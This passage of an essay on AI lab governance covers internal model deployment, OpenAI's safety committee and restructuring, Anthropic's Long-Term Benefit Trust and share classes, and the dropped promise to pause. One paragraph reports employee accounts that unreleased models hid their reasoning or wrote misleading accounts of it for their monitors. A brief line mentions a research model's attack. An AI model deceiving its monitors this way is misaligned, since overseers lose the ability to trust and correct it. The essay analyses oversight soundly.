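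The power can matter even if the committee never uses it, since managers may fix a problem to avoid a confrontation. But the committee may also leave its power unused because it always agrees with managers, and outsiders can't tell which is the case. OpenAI could help by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed each year, how many changes it required and how many launches it delayed, which would reveal almost nothing useful to competitors.

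### Models used only inside the company

These checks matter most when a company is about to launch a model. But labs also use models internally, often for months before launch, and some are never launched. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) defined internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. They wrote that rules for governing such use appeared to be absent.

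A lab's release process may not cover internal use of its models. There is no launch date by which staff must finish the tests, and no customer expects a safety report. Evaluators who come in shortly before a release may arrive after agents have been using the company's code and computers for weeks. A research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack may never be tested for release.

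OpenAI's committee can review how the company develops models and require precautions, but it has explicit power to halt only releases. Until August 2026, OpenAI applied its monitoring mainly to the work it considered riskiest, not to every training run and test in which a model could use tools.

Delaying a release can increase the danger inside a company. Suppose a lab runs 2,000 agents on its newest model for 60 days before launch, or 120,000 agent-days. If it postpones the launch by 30 days and the agents keep working, the total rises to 180,000. The public is safer for a month, but the lab has taken 50% more internal risk. A delay reduces both public and internal risk only if the lab also limits its own use of the model, as OpenAI did with part of its work on Astra.

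OpenAI has since begun to treat internal use as a separate decision. Models based on Astra must pass alignment tests before staff can use them. Only some employees get a new model before it becomes more widely available as a coding agent. The test requirement is a real constraint, although its value depends on who can waive a failed test, and labs should record that as carefully as they record a launch.

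Stix and colleagues proposed two separate bodies, a team to supervise internal use and a board to oversee the decisions. They also wanted companies to share information about the capabilities and safeguards of internal models with certain government agencies. Regulators might not need new laws for all of this, because "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release in most of the more than 20 enacted or proposed legal texts the researchers examined, though a lab's lawyers would probably prefer the narrower reading.

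Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that their companies can release their best models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for their monitors.

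Some of the employees expect researchers to find a technical solution, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models internal. The companies could then sell the results of the models' work in science or business without giving customers access to the models. Several people feared that executives would put profits before safety.

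Keeping models inside the company would protect the public from criminals who might misuse them, but it would do little about a model that attacks other organizations by itself. It would also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else could examine. Stix and colleagues warned that a lab might use its best models to speed up its own research, pull further ahead of its competitors and gather power without outsiders noticing. An executive could profit from keeping models inside while describing the policy as caution.

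Most of these accounts are anonymous, and readers cannot check them against the labs' records, but the companies did not dismiss them in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that put it at a disadvantage. The spokesperson gave the example of a recent model for which Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first large stage of training, to improve security. No release process would have required that delay, because the model did not yet exist.

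## Whether a safety mission survives growth and new money

Anthropic could afford to delay that pre-training run, and its leaders wanted to, but either could change. A young lab with a few dozen researchers can turn away an investor who dislikes its caution. Once the lab owes suppliers billions of dollars a year, its founders may find that investor much harder to refuse, even if their beliefs haven't changed.

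An organization can change direction without drifting from its mission. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes to fight polio. After vaccines had largely defeated the disease in the United States, the charity turned to birth defects, and few people would call that a betrayal. A change looks more like drift when the original problem remains and the new direction brings in more money.

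### What pulls an organization off course

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik explained much of what organizations do by their dependence on whoever supplies their money, materials, staff or permissions. A supplier has most influence when the organization badly needs what it provides and can't easily get it elsewhere. Managers start by granting the supplier's requests and later avoid plans it might dislike, so the supplier may never need to threaten them. Employees who handle the relationship well also gain power inside the organization.

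In the 1970s, Pfeffer and Salancik studied departments at the University of Illinois. Those that brought in outside grants tended to be the most powerful, and powerful departments got larger budgets than expected from their student numbers. A product team that earns most of a lab's revenue might win arguments with safety staff in the same way. But the study covered only one university, and strong departments may simply have been better at winning grants. Depending on others for resources also doesn't determine what managers do, since they can look for other suppliers or lobby to change the rules.

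In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a less visible process, in which an organization adopts a structure, such as an ethics office, because regulators, customers or recruits expect one. Following the office's advice would slow ordinary work, so managers keep the office but avoid checking whether it changes anything. Outsiders see the office and trust the organization more.

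Meyer and Rowan's article was mostly theoretical, but later researchers found similar behaviour in business. In 1994 James Westphal and Edward Zajac reported that many large American companies had adopted long-term incentive plans for their chief executives and then made little or no use of them. It is harder to say whether the idea fits OpenAI's safety committee, because its proceedings are confidential.

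Paying customers can also pull an organization away from its mission. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) examines hybrids, organizations that pursue a social mission by selling things. Customers pay at once and leave if they are unhappy, whereas the people a mission is meant to help often pay nothing and may not know the organization exists. Managers can also count sales every week but may need years to measure social benefits. As a result, the organization gradually shifts money and attention towards its customers.

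Microfinance, the business of lending small sums to poor people, is a common example of how commercial funding might weaken a mission. Robert Cull and two other economists found in 2009 that commercial microfinance banks made larger loans than nonprofit lenders and that women made up a smaller share of their customers. This fits the theory, but the banks may have chosen different customers from the start, and successful borrowers may later need larger loans.

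Ebrahim and colleagues distinguished two types of hybrid. A differentiated hybrid keeps its social and commercial work apart, so drift is likely to show up in the budget. Wolf and Mair (2019) explain in *Governance in integrated hybrid organizations* that an integrated hybrid pursues both goals through a single activity. Drift is harder to see there because managers can relabel whatever customers want as the mission.

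Customers will pay for some of a safety-focused lab's safety work, but not all of it. The lab could therefore spend more on safety every year while shifting money towards the work that customers value. Its board would need separate figures for spending on the safety work that customers won't pay for to notice this shift.

### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI's nonprofit received about $130 million in donations, far too little to train frontier models for long. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, but the nonprofit's directors kept legal control.

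On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who followed, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they depended on staff who could leave together for a company with plenty of computing power. Employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many may have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because the directors explained their decision so badly. In either case, the nonprofit's control was real enough to work for a few days, but it did not survive a conflict with the staff.

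The crisis is an imperfect test of whether a board can enforce safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed it for OpenAI, which said the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. The departures that followed are more worrying. According to Caputo, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left between the change of directors and October 2024.

The Harvard researchers Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter think mission guardians can harm both investors and the mission. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their main example, the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed to have independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

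In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. American states sold Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, though the dispute may not have caused the whole fall. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who tried to remove Altman lost their influence while he kept his job.

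Fried's comparison is a good warning against giving guardians a power they can use only in a catastrophe. But it doesn't show that OpenAI would have been safer if the directors had done nothing. Altman might have gained just as much control, but more slowly and with less public attention.

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control while it was raising $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and investors wanted a more ordinary company. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When it restructured in October 2025, it removed the cap on profits and left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares. The foundation also kept the power to appoint every director of the company and kept the safety committee, which can halt a release.

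Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are mostly overseeing themselves. Fried told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board. Fried also suspects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if the terms got in the way of a stock market listing. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the conversion, but Fried thinks this matters little as long as the foundation keeps its powers over safety.

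### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's founders designed a safeguard for its safety mission before the company had much revenue. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but members of the public whom its products might harm cannot. The company therefore gave five trustees, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, the right to elect some of its directors.

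The trustees hold Class T shares, which let them elect directors but give them no share of the profits. At first they could elect one director out of five, and that number was due to rise to three as time passed and the company raised more money. They can now elect four of seven. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's stock market filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees objected to a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them.

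According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board in April 2026. One of the four resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trustees had still not filled the seat in early October. That left three directors from the Trust and three others, with the chief executive normally able to break a tie. By leaving the seat empty for five months, the trustees gave up the Trust's majority without anyone having to challenge it.

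The Trust also had trouble keeping its members. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His departure left only three trustees, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Nothing suggests that he favoured the company as a trustee. But other trustees may now wonder whether they could get a good job there too, which might tempt them to favour it. Anthropic could remove that temptation by refusing to hire trustees for two years after they leave.

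Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and serve one-year terms, which their fellow trustees can renew. They also choose new trustees, but must first notify a board committee that includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report). Having to give notice constrains the trustees less than a veto would, but a trustee who wants another term has reason to get on with colleagues who may value good relations with the company.

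Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the Trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its first members included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. By October 2026, its members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. These trustees may struggle to tell whether a director is asking managers the right questions about a model, although they can ask for information and advice, and choosing directors doesn't require expertise in machine learning.

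### Who can overrule the trustees

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the Trust's lawyers, described three ways to change the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called this third way a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong, and said the required majority would grow as the Trust gained power.

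Critics worried that the failsafe might make the Trust useless. A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that the public did not know how large a majority shareholders needed to use it. The same writer later obtained the company's charter and found some voting thresholds in it, but wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the concerns still stood in some form.

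Fried, by contrast, thinks trustees whom investors can dismiss will push for moderate changes and back off before a crisis, which makes the arrangement more workable than OpenAI's. He is probably right about everyday disputes. But the Trust exists mainly for extreme cases, such as a profitable model that is too dangerous to release, when investors would gain the most from removing the Trust.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed who holds power in the company. The seven co-founders received a single share, called Class F, that carries 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the three directors the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz reads this as meaning that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave, but Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote, so they could overrule the trustees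 without risking their jobs.

The Trust might protect the mission from outside investors, but it would help little if the founders and staff drifted from it. Many employees own shares, and most would find it easier to believe that a model is safe if releasing it would make them rich. But they might also resist a reckless chief executive. Nobody can tell which is more likely, because the Trust and the founders have never publicly disagreed.

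Anthropic's founders will have less money at stake than their votes suggest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which implies that together they own roughly a tenth of the company. All have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and just over half of the general vote. Giving away the shares should weaken the profit motive, but the founders could still want to win the AI race or dislike admitting a mistake.

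Suppliers may influence Anthropic without holding any votes. By September 2026, the company had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due within 12 months (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so those payments would exceed a year's revenue if sales stopped growing.

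The share sales brought in about $117 billion, enough to cover about 20 months of payments at that rate. Seven chip and computing companies, including Google and Nvidia, bought some of the shares. Their shares carry no general vote, but Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reported that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long pause could make such targets harder to meet. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

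### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder responsible for the policy, said in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic had hoped its commitments would lead to legislation or an international treaty, but that neither had come. He argued that if Anthropic stopped alone, other companies would go ahead and Anthropic would lose the credibility to warn about risks.

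Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies and had joined Anthropic, gave another reason. He wrote that the old commitments had pressured staff to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. Assessors had a strong reason not to admit that a model was too dangerous, because doing so could have stopped the company's main work.

An example with invented numbers shows when Karnofsky would be right. Suppose that under a strict rule, assessors admit the danger in 30% of dangerous cases, and the company always pauses when they do. The rule averts 30% of dangers. Under a softer rule, assessors admit the danger in 80% of dangerous cases, and the company responds by adding safeguards that work half the time. This averts 40% of dangers, so the softer rule is better, but it would be worse if the safeguards worked less than 37.5% of the time.

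The company could also have kept the strict rule and asked outsiders to do the assessments. That would have reduced the pressure on its own staff, though outsiders who depend on the company for access would have felt some of it too. But it would not have answered Kaplan's point about competitors.

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer accepted that Anthropic's reasoning made sense on its own terms but found the change unsettling. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" commit to certain precautions alone, and Hashim thought "will not" would be more accurate. He concluded that if the lab most committed to safety could not keep a voluntary promise to pause, such promises do not work, and governments should set rules companies cannot discard.

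OpenAI and Google were already training frontier models when Anthropic made the promise, so Kaplan could have made much the same argument about competition then. By 2026 Anthropic had far more to lose from a pause, and there was still no law that bound everyone. This looks a good deal like mission drift, although a company that sincerely changed its mind about how best to reduce risk might have behaved the same way.

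Anthropic kept one exception, promising to follow its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its competitors. But a company with a long lead loses fairly little by pausing, and the exception does not apply in a close race, when the company is most tempted to hurry. Anthropic could make this promise more useful by letting an outside body judge the size of its lead.

In the same week, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful uses", including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It did so even though the government threatened serious consequences, so the company does not always put money first. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory may explain part of the difference. Anthropic had many customers besides the government, but no substitute for a place at the frontier.

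Trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board about two months after the revision, so the revision is weak evidence of what such a majority would do. A better test would be a proposal by managers to weaken another commitment while Trust-appointed directors hold four of the seven seats.

### Charities and public institutes

A nonprofit has no investors to satisfy, but it can still drift towards the interests of whoever supplies what it needs. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect METR to drift towards the labs' interests, because the access labs provide is harder to replace than any one donor's money. METR's reluctance to contest redactions fits this.

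Over several years, however, METR has mostly gained freedom to publish. Growth probably helped, because an evaluator with a good reputation and plenty of money can refuse bad terms. Apollo's decision to become a business carries more risk that it will drift towards serving its customers' interests.

Public institutes can drift towards the priorities of the ministers who fund them, as the changes of remit in 2025 showed. An institute may also end up existing only for show if a government announces testing agreements but labs withhold their most important models. An institute that keeps its name and budget but asks fewer awkward questions can drift for years, because this is harder to notice than a change of remit.

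Outsiders could watch for this kind of drift by comparing an organization's behavior over time. Suppose an evaluator contests 12 of 20 redactions by the labs in one year and 4 of 20 two years later. The labs might have become more reasonable, or the evaluator more timid. A second organization that read both sets of redactions in confidence could judge which explanation was better.

### Devices against drift

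Founders have tried to protect missions in several ways, and each leaves someone able to undo the protection.

| Device | Example | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit charter | Anthropic and OpenAI | Directors' freedom to put the mission before profit | It rarely forces them to do so |
| Trust that elects directors | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of board seats | Others may be able to overrule it |
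| Endowment | The OpenAI Foundation's shares | Money for the mission | The guardian gains when the company grows |
| Sunset date | The end of the Anthropic founders' special share | Against permanent control by a few people | A useful protection may expire too |
| Outside enforcement | State attorneys general | Promises that insiders want to drop | Officials may lack time or expertise |

Charters give directors a legal justification for caution. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its charter requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But directors have wide latitude in how they do this, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the requirement. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is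 less. A wealthy charity could therefore buy enough Anthropic stock to bring a case, though it might well lose.

Research on hybrid organizations gives some support for using trusts. Pache, Battilana and Spencer found that boards helped to preserve several goals when their structure guaranteed representation for each goal and prevented shifts in membership. Directors also had to understand one another and work well with managers. OpenAI's board in 2023 had no guaranteed seats for defenders of the mission, so those directors lost their influence when they left. If an Anthropic director leaves, the Trust can appoint a replacement.

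Fried and Reiter argue that only three for-profit companies have ever had mission guardians who could override investors, but this count depends on a narrow definition. When the news agency Reuters went public in 1984, trustees received a special share that let them outvote other shareholders to protect its independence. No single owner could hold 15% or more. In 2008 the trustees waived that limit so that a wealthy buyer, the Thomson family's company, could take a majority. The trust survived and the company kept its editorial principles, but the trustees had given up one of their strongest protections.

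An endowment works best when its value doesn't depend on the company it is meant to restrain. Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and those shares were worth about $75 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. If delaying a model halved the share price, the fund would lose about $37 billion. Gradually selling the shares and buying a mix of other investments would reduce this conflict of interest, both for the fund and for the OpenAI Foundation.

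Sunset clauses can limit founders as well as investors. The special share held by Anthropic's founders ends once fewer than three of the seven have stayed in their joint company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share ends, the board will split into groups elected in different years, which will make a quick takeover harder. This sequence makes sense if the founders are good guardians of the mission now but nobody can vouch for their successors. But if the founders themselves drift from the mission, outsiders may have to wait decades for them to leave.

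A lab could also agree to announce any weakening of a safety commitment 12 months before it takes effect. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, but not in time to help with its next model, and legislators and customers would have had a year to respond. In an emergency, a lab could reasonably make its rules stricter without waiting.

Outside enforcement is the only device in the table that doesn't depend mainly on people with a stake in the company. The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it began as a charity, and officials can hold a charity to its purpose. Anthropic was never a charity. Its Trust answers legally to the company and to large, long-standing shareholders, according to Morley and colleagues, and members of the public cannot enforce it. So although OpenAI has drifted further from its original form, it is subject to stronger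 outside enforcement.

Attorneys general have limits too. They win or lose office for reasons unrelated to AI, most of their staff know little about frontier models, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can threaten to move its business to another state. Their agreement with OpenAI would be harder to loosen quietly if any change required a public hearing and a written explanation.
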